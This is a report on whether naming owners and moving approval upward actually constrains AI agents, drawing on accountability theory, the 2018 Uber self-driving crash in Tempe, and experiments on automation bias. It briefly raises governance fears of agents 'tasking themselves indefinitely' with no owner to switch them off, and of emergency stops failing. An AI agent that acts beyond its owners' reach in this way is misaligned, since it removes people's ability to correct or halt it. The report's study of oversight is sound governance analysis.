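# Do named owners and senior oversight constrain what AI systems do?

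## What accountability is and how it could change what an AI system does

Accountability for artificial intelligence means making people answer for what AI systems do. This has become harder as organisations have begun to use AI agents, which can send messages, change files or move money on their own, whereas earlier software only produced text or scores for a person to act on. A large organisation may run many agents at once, started by different teams, and lose track of what they do. Governance practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off, and found it difficult to monitor every agent and decision.

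Organisations tend to use two arrangements to hold people accountable for AI systems. One is to name an owner, a person of any rank whom the organisation records as answerable for a particular system. The other is to move approval or supervision up to a senior manager, a risk officer or the board. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a named person for every consequential decision about AI, including the standing instructions that agents carry out, because responsibility otherwise gets lost in committees. They add that if the record of a decision can change nothing, "the name is decoration". It is still unclear whether either arrangement constrains a system, meaning that it changes what the system does. Much of the evidence comes from simpler automation and from banking, where organisations have tried these arrangements longest.

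### Answering to someone

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a veto by the forum or a ruined reputation. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that the forum never imposes, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information.

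By this standard, a register that lists an owner for each AI system meets part of the requirement by identifying an actor. Accountability begins only when a particular person or body can demand an explanation from that owner, judge it and act on that judgment. Publishing the register would not be enough, because public information does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by anyone in particular. Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability for this reason.

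Accountability in this sense means that the actor explains what has already happened. It can still affect what happens next, because people who expect hard questions prepare for them. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies in advance. The hope that naming an owner will constrain an AI system depends heavily on that anticipation.

### Many hands

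The case for making one person accountable rests on the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she named it as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. AI agents add more contributors. One company trains the model, another builds the agent around it, a manager writes its instructions, an IT department grants its permissions, and a stranger's message triggers it.

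When many people contribute to a harm, each can point to the others. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would clear every contributor and leave nobody responsible. But he accepts that even careful division of blame can leave some harm unaccounted for, because the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. He therefore proposes appointing particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they fail, "we will know whom to blame", even where many others contributed to the disaster.

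Under Thompson's proposal, overseers need both knowledge of the organisation and independence from it, and these conflict because much of the knowledge comes from friendly insiders. They also need powers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an American commission recommended a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordination, but the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. Thompson is also wary of adding layers of overseers. The layers tend to duplicate each other's work, which recreates the problem of many hands, and somebody must still oversee the top layer. He accepts such a hierarchy in some cases, with modifications.

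Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability when many people contributed to a failure, which he calls the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. A named owner is like the person at the top, but can hold any rank the organisation chooses. The owner answers because of their position, even if someone else wrote the faulty instruction, which saves the forum a long inquiry. Named owners also face the moral objection that Bovens raises against making the person at the top answer for everyone, which is that the punishment may bear little relation to the person's own conduct.

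### Control and oversight

Someone can answer for a system without being able to stop it. Bovens calls accountability a form of control, but he uses "control" broadly, for any power over another's conduct. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use a narrower sense that suits AI systems better. They define control as operational measures that work before or during a system's operation, such as programmed limits or a person who must approve an action. Oversight is either review after the event or a function of management and governance, such as an audit. Some oversight aims at prevention, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults. Because finding a fault prevents nothing until someone acts on it, Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight requires control.

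This matters when responsibility is moved upward, because the higher a body is, the more of its work is oversight. Cullen and Brennan, in *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (2017), studied an extreme case, the boards of investment funds. They conducted 25 interviews with directors, mostly of funds based in Ireland, and put their findings to a six-hour focus group. The board legally governs the fund, but in practice the firm that created the fund, known as its promoter, selects the directors, picks the service providers, sets the strategy, and then brings its decisions to the board to ratify. One director told them, "It's oversight; it cannot be control". Nine of the 14 non-executive directors they interviewed sat on more than 20 boards each.

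Cullen and Brennan classify supervision by whether supervisors observe the work directly and whether they can act on it directly. Supervisors who control can do both, while those who monitor observe directly but do not act. Those who oversee see the work only at a distance and can obtain results only through another party, which for a fund board is the promoter it is supposed to be checking. The study's interviews support the conclusion that fund boards could oversee but could not control or monitor. Manheim and Homewood cite the study as proof of a broader claim, that boards cannot do all three at once. Cullen and Brennan extend their finding only to boards that have legal responsibility but limited power, such as those of subsidiaries and state-owned companies.

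### Formal and real authority

Even a superior with an undisputed right to decide may in fact decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their economic model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the chance of success by working harder at it. A superior who is informed picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. A superior who is not informed does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to guess. That proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

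*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose she has time to look properly into one proposal in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the subordinate is informed about eight in ten (*e* = 0.8). She holds formal authority in every case but makes the real choice in only 10% of them. The subordinate's choice goes through in 72%, and in the other 18% neither knows enough and nothing happens. If the two agree closely (α = 0.9), she loses little and can expect about 0.75*B*. If α = 0.5, she can expect 0.46*B*.

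Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. Both tend to increase with rank. An organisation that moves an approval upward therefore gets a more senior approver but may lose scrutiny, unless it also gives that person the necessary information and time. The extreme case is a responsibility vacuum, in which decisions go through although nobody has both the authority to approve them and the capacity to understand them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer checking from above also gives the subordinate less reason to find things out, because the superior decides for herself more often.

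In this model, the subordinate is a person whose interests an employer can appeal to. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the vocabulary of delegation applies to AI agents but this assumption does not. An agent's dispositions may diverge from what its user wants, and incentives are not the way to correct them. A manager also cannot rely on talking to the agent to correct it, as she might with a colleague. People can instead set limits and instructions beforehand, inspect the results afterwards, and revise the limits.

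### How a name could reach a machine

Accountability can change an AI system's behaviour only through what people do to the system, because the system does not fear dismissal. A small invented example shows how many steps this takes.

An online shop runs an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues about 400 refunds a day, each of up to £200. The shop names a customer-service manager as the agent's owner, and the finance director questions her about refunds every month. Then a colleague rewrites the returns policy carelessly, and the agent starts refunding some customers who have no valid claim. For the manager's accountability to change this, she must expect the finance director's questions and care about them. She must also look at the refunds, recognise the bad ones and decide to act. Someone must then change the agent's instructions or reduce its permissions, soon enough to matter.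 Only this last step directly affects the agent, so if any earlier step fails, the agent will keep issuing bad refunds even though it has a named owner.

Six conditions follow from these steps.

- Information: the manager has to learn what the agent is doing. She needs to see refunds next to the complaints that prompted them, since a monthly total would hide the fault. Her name helps a little here, because a colleague who notices something odd knows whom to tell.
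- Understanding: she has to be able to tell a wrong refund from a right one and trace it to the policy. For some systems nobody can do this quickly. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even its developers often do not understand.
- Authority: she needs the right to stop or change the agent, including when the sales department objects.
- Technical means: a switch, a permission or a limit has to exist, and it has to work. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the question of whether anyone can stop a system from the question of whether an identifiable person is in a position to decide to.
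- Time: she has to be able to find the fault and act on it before the harm is done, or at least before it grows.
- Motive: she needs a reason to act that outweighs her reasons not to. If her bonus depends on how fast customers get an answer, the finance director's monthly questions may not be enough.

This list of six conditions is a working synthesis, and other writers group the requirements differently. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for information, authority, independence and time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an authority boundary, a checkpoint suited to the risk, an independent basis for judgement and a stopping effect as requirements for oversight at the moment of action. In this report, independence falls under motive when the worry is pressure on the owner, and under information when the worry is that she sees only what the system reports about itself. Tests of a real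 arrangement can start from the same six conditions.

Time is the easiest condition to illustrate with figures. If a proper check of one refund takes five minutes and the manager can spare an hour a day, her verification capacity (the number of decisions she can check with understanding in a given time) is 12 refunds a day out of 400. If one refund in ten is wrong, a random dozen will include at least one bad case on about 72% of days, and she will soon notice. If one in a hundred is wrong, that happens on only about 11% of days. Over 20 working days she would have about a 91% chance of finding a bad refund, but by then the agent would have issued around 80 of them. Being more conscientious would improve these odds only slightly. Faster agents leave even less time for checking, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail against systems that act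 in novel situations or take irreversible steps.

The £200 ceiling, by contrast, is a technical limit, a restriction built into the system or its permissions, and it applies at any hour without anyone having to make a decision. Somebody chose it, though, and an owner who expects questions has a reason to choose it carefully. Accountability may constrain a fast system mainly in this way, by giving a person a motive to set limits in advance, while there is still time to think.

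Naming an owner supplies motive if the owner must answer to a forum, and it sometimes supplies formal authority. It does not by itself supply the other four conditions. Moving approval to more senior people adds authority, but it can reduce information, understanding and time unless the organisation takes steps to preserve them. Motive can also encourage bad decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients, and they want reviews to judge the quality of a decision rather than its outcome. In the shop, a manager who answers only for money lost could protect herself by having the agent refuse honest customers.

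### Preventing harm, correcting it and assigning blame

Suppose the finance director discovers the bad refunds and dismisses the manager. The shop has assigned blame, but the agent will issue the same refunds the next morning unless somebody has also changed its instructions. Testing the new policy text before the agent used it would have prevented the harm. Recovering the money and fixing the instructions would correct it.

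What the system can do determines which of these an organisation needs. A shop can often reverse a payment, and Manheim and Homewood note that banks reverse some frauds they catch late. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for intervention while the agent is still acting, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step. It also reports the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

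*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a loan-servicing agent that proposes freezing customers' accounts and a human reviewer who approves the proposals. The reviewer handles 300 a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The reviewer is a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The book places the remedy earlier, when the agent infers something about a customer and uses it as grounds for a freeze. It argues that the lender should answer for the frozen accounts, but acknowledges that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its proposals.

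Blame can still do some good, because the prospect of it gives managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand. Manheim and Homewood count this among the benefits of review after the event, but add that the prospect of blame also gives firms a reason to hide failures or not to look for them. Blame changes what the system does only if the next owner can do something that the last one could not, or did not. Thompson's tests for fair blame are similar. He holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, and he does not accept ignorance as an excuse from anyone who should have known. An owner who cannot see what the system is doing and has no power over it has a good excuse, and for the same reasons has little chance of constraining it.

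## The Uber test car in Tempe: one operator held responsible

Rafaela Vasquez had more direct power over a machine than many named owners have, because she could take control of it by touching the brake. She operated a test car for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the company's self-driving system. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, her car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between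 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It predicted that an "other" object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

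| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class and predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar first detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
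| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other, stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering plan fails; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounds; system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied whenever preventing a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to take over, although the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the crash. If not, it sounded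 an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

Removing the delay would probably not have saved Herzberg. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum at the permitted rate, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The more serious failure came in the preceding four seconds, when the sensors were tracking her but the software kept discarding the record of her movement.

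### What only Uber could change

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation turned both off whenever its own system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course. In its tests, a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

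Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one sat behind the wheel and the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that simplified the logging and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. In Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), former employees recalled leaders demanding that operators "crush miles", and a manager who trained the operators said his colleagues were uneasy about the change. Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. The NTSB found that the change left one fewer person watching the road and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from it.

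Uber knew about jaywalkers, a hazard its software handled badly, and in effect relied on the operator to deal with them. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber had less assurance that the operator would be watching. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

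Uber's executives and lawyers had also been warned. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed them that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Fortune (2018). He urged Uber to put the second operator back and shrink the fleet, Wired reported. Vasquez was still alone in the car when it crashed.

### What the operator did and could have done

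Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's personal phone throughout the trip. The camera recorded her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its log showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging app on a second phone, on her knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023).

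When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was still leaving a curve, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their own lanes, so the NTSB did not expect a human driver to notice her that early. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 243 feet away. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Tempe's police ran their own analysis and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

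These findings support the view that Vasquez was rightly held responsible. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones in moving cars. An operator Uber had fired for taking a photograph at the wheel told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his. Vasquez also does not meet Thompson's conditions for an excuse, since she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

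But Uber could have foreseen Vasquez's lapse. She had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a form of automation bias that the NTSB calls automation complacency. The board described humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had already caught 18 operators with their phones, so it had good reason not to rely on an operator's attention to stop the car. Vasquez's negligence and Uber's poor design are compatible explanations, and the board gave both. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

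### Where the blame went

Of these parties, only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, referred the question of Uber's liability to neighbouring Yavapai County because it had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The following month investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving division. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a colleague, a crash was only a matter of time.

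In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, an operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level that mattered, and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging.

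Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. One exception is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software fault gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians could tell that it had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The Tempe crash was sudden and well publicised. Within days the police had released video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault.

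The concept describes well how punishment was distributed in Tempe, since the NTSB found several contributors and only the operator faced a charge. It describes control less well, because Vasquez could have prevented this collision, whereas the Therac-25 technicians could not have prevented the overdoses. But she had no control over how often the car would need her to intervene, or over what would happen if she failed to. Elish, who wrote before the NTSB's final report, asks whether it was reasonable to give anyone the role of safety driver, a criticism that holds even if Vasquez performed the role badly.

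### Which consequences changed how the cars drove

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it had made several changes to the cars themselves:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
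- The one-second delay was gone, and the car would brake hard even if it could only soften an impact.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority.
- The top speed fell from 45 to 25 mph.

Uber re-ran the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This was the company's own test, but the software changes address the faults the NTSB identified.

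Uber also brought back the second operator and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor. These measures didn't change how the software drove, but they made a person more likely to step in. A new safety department and separately signed phone policies could affect the cars only through later decisions.

All these changes came before the decision not to charge Uber, and well before anyone charged Vasquez, so her punishment cannot have caused them. It may have made safety drivers elsewhere more careful, but it could not have altered any software. Pressures on the company are more plausible causes. Arizona had barred Uber, the company had commissioned an outside review, and federal investigators were raising safety problems with its managers in meetings. In Bovens's terms, Uber was an actor facing several forums at once. The record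 does not show how much those forums influenced the changes, beyond the shock of the death and Uber's own interest in getting its cars back on the road.

### A legal reply from Britain

The UK legislated in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to move responsibility away from the person in the seat. Someone in an authorised car whose self-driving feature is on, who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it, is a "user-in-charge". With some exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. According to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, primary responsibility passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, which is named on a public register. The entity must also ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the test on which the government authorised it, according to another firm, Slaughter and May. Insurers remain responsible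 for compensating other road users under an earlier law. A car that travels with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

The Act therefore places the duty on a company that can rewrite the software or withdraw the car. Its immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it covers only authorised vehicles, and hers was a development car that needed someone to watch the road. It would not protect safety drivers in British trials of unauthorised cars either.

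Nobody can yet say whether the Act changes how companies build cars, because its main provisions are not in force. The government planned to have it operating in 2026, then postponed this to late 2027, according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. In February 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* described the detailed regulations as still to come, and in September Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still listed full implementation as a future step.

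### The six conditions

Vasquez met most of the six conditions for constraining a system, at least for this one collision.

- Information: she had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. The system told her nothing about its changing classifications, and its only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.
- Understanding: she had completed at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.
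- Authority: she could take over whenever she judged it necessary. She had no say over staffing, software or Volvo's brakes. Only after the crash did Uber introduce a procedure by which any employee could request a halt to testing on safety grounds.
- Technical means: steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob would have disengaged the system at once.
- Time: two to four seconds was enough for an attentive driver, but the job required her to be ready for those seconds throughout a shift. Uber's limit was ten hours of driving, which it later cut to four in the driver's seat.
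- Motive: she risked dismissal for using a phone, but supervisors so rarely checked that the threat had little force. The later camera system made detection much more likely without making the penalty any harsher.

Uber's managers were better placed than the operator to prevent the death because they had months to act. They had the authority and the engineers to change the cars, and they knew about the jaywalking and the operators' phone use. Their understanding of safety was weaker, since the head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management. They also appear to have had little incentive to act while the company was rewarding miles driven.

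## Experiments on people made accountable for automated work

Experiments can test whether accountability makes people more careful, because researchers can make randomly chosen participants answerable for their work and compare their mistakes with everyone else's. The Tempe crash allows no such comparison, so nobody can tell from it whether Rafaela Vasquez would have watched the road if she had expected to explain herself after every shift. Psychologists have run accountability experiments since at least the 1980s, at first on ordinary judgements and later on people who work with automated aids. The participants could not change how the aid or AI system worked, so the experiments test only whether accountability makes a person check more carefully.

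### When having to answer improves judgement

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found no general benefit. Accountability made people think harder and more self-critically mainly when they learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know their audience's views. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

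An earlier experiment helps explain why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, compared people who knew their audience's views with people who did not. Those who knew the audience's views, and had not yet committed themselves, simply moved towards them. Those who did not know considered more sides of the question. Accountability led people who had already taken a position to spend most of their effort justifying it.

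Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability reduces errors caused by inattention but cannot supply knowledge that a person lacks. It can make decisions worse when the wrong choice is the easiest to defend. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

Many named owners work under the less helpful conditions. The manager of the refund agent described earlier knows that the finance director cares about money. Each month she answers for refunds the agent has already issued, under instructions she has already accepted. These findings suggest that she will put much of her effort into explaining the figures. The shop could keep her as the owner but require her, for example, to explain her testing of a new returns policy to a reviewer whose opinion she cannot predict, before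 the policy takes effect. This is an extrapolation, since much of the research used short laboratory tasks and the manager's job lasts for years.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it. It can also lead them to follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it, which is called an error of commission. Vasquez's lapse resembles an error of omission, because the car's alert came too late to help.

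In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how common these errors are. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

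Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. They guessed that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors. Even so, they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. An organisation in this position has good reason to keep the aid and to look for a way to make people check it.

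*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors among people working with an imperfect automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. The omission errors happened when participants' attention slipped and they missed events the aid had not announced. The commission errors happened when participants followed the aid's wrong instructions, partly because they overlooked the other instruments and partly because they thought the aid's judgement was better than their own.

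What an owner has to answer for probably matters, because a manager who answers for speed gains no new reason to check a machine that speeds up the work. The result also fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion, since the correct information was on the screen and participants only had to look at it.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, put pilots of highly automated airliners through simulated flights and made some of them accountable. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also looked at whether people perceived themselves as accountable.

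The experimenter's demand may have added little because airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator. The link with felt accountability is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Still, an organisation that enters a person's name in a register cannot assume that the person feels answerable, or that someone who already feels answerable will check more carefully.

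In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable, and the researchers made some of the students accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students. The sample was small, with about 13 students in each of the four groups if the researchers divided them evenly.

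Habit can also weaken the effect of accountability. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research in which AI systems that give direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A single laboratory session may therefore overstate how carefully an owner will check after months of mostly correct output.

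### Managers and the AI employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied the question for generative AI, starting with a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. About a week later, the researchers invited the survey respondents to an experiment, which 857 completed. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

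Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told one group, chosen at random, that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told another group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee they supervised. The documents were identical across groups, so any difference in the errors found came from how the managers reviewed them.

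The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of which contain errors. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and F1 is 0.50. A manager who flagged 100 passages and caught all 20 errors would have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. Missing errors and flagging correct passages therefore both lower the score.

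Across all managers, the label made almost no difference to the average F1 score, which was about 0.48 with both the AI tool and the AI employee. The margin of error on the difference runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely. Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant average effect on any of their main outcomes.

They did find effects among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. The March 2026 draft of the paper gives these figures, with changes in points:

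| Measure | Change, all managers | Listed agents: AI tool | Listed agents: AI employee | Change, listed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score (out of 100) | 0 | 44 | 37 | −7 |
| Recall (%) | 0 | 37 | 30 | −7 |
| Precision (%) | −3 | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost (%) | +3 | 50 | 72 | +22 |
| Responsibility given to self (%) | −2 | 51 | 42 | −9 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system (%) | +3 | 19 | 27 | +8 |

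The seven-point fall in F1 is about 16% of the 44 points these managers scored with the AI tool. The same managers did not review a human employee's drafts any worse, so the effect does not seem to come from supervising an employee in general. In an interview, one manager said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers kept formal authority over the documents, while some of the real authority passed to the drafter.

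### Whether asking for another review is passing the buck

When managers had nothing at stake in requesting a further review, 98% of those in the AI tool group asked for one. The researchers therefore asked again, but now a manager who requested a review gained three reward tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. The 22-point rise comes from this second version.

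Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect, according to *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), an article about a later version of the paper. A request for review records that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the blame if an error is found. Wiles gave a similar interpretation in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, describing managers who treat the work as already somebody else's job.

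The March draft also supports a more favorable reading. Managers in the subgroup found only 30% of the errors on average when the drafts came from the AI employee, so most of them stood to gain by asking for help. Their decisions about whether to ask matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often than with the AI tool. They checked less well, but they were also more likely to ask a colleague for help when they had checked badly.

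Whether the final documents would be worse depends on that colleague, and Heil notes that the researchers did not observe any later review. Suppose a second reviewer finds 37% of the errors the first one missed, and that referrals do not depend on how well the first one did. With the AI tool, the manager finds 37% of the errors and refers the work half of the time, so the two reviewers together catch about 49%. With the AI employee, the manager finds 30% and refers the work 72% of the time, and the total is also about 49%, but the organisation needs 44% more second reviews to reach it. If the second reviewer finds only 30% of the remaining errors, the total with the AI employee falls to 45%.

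### How the result became "18% fewer errors"

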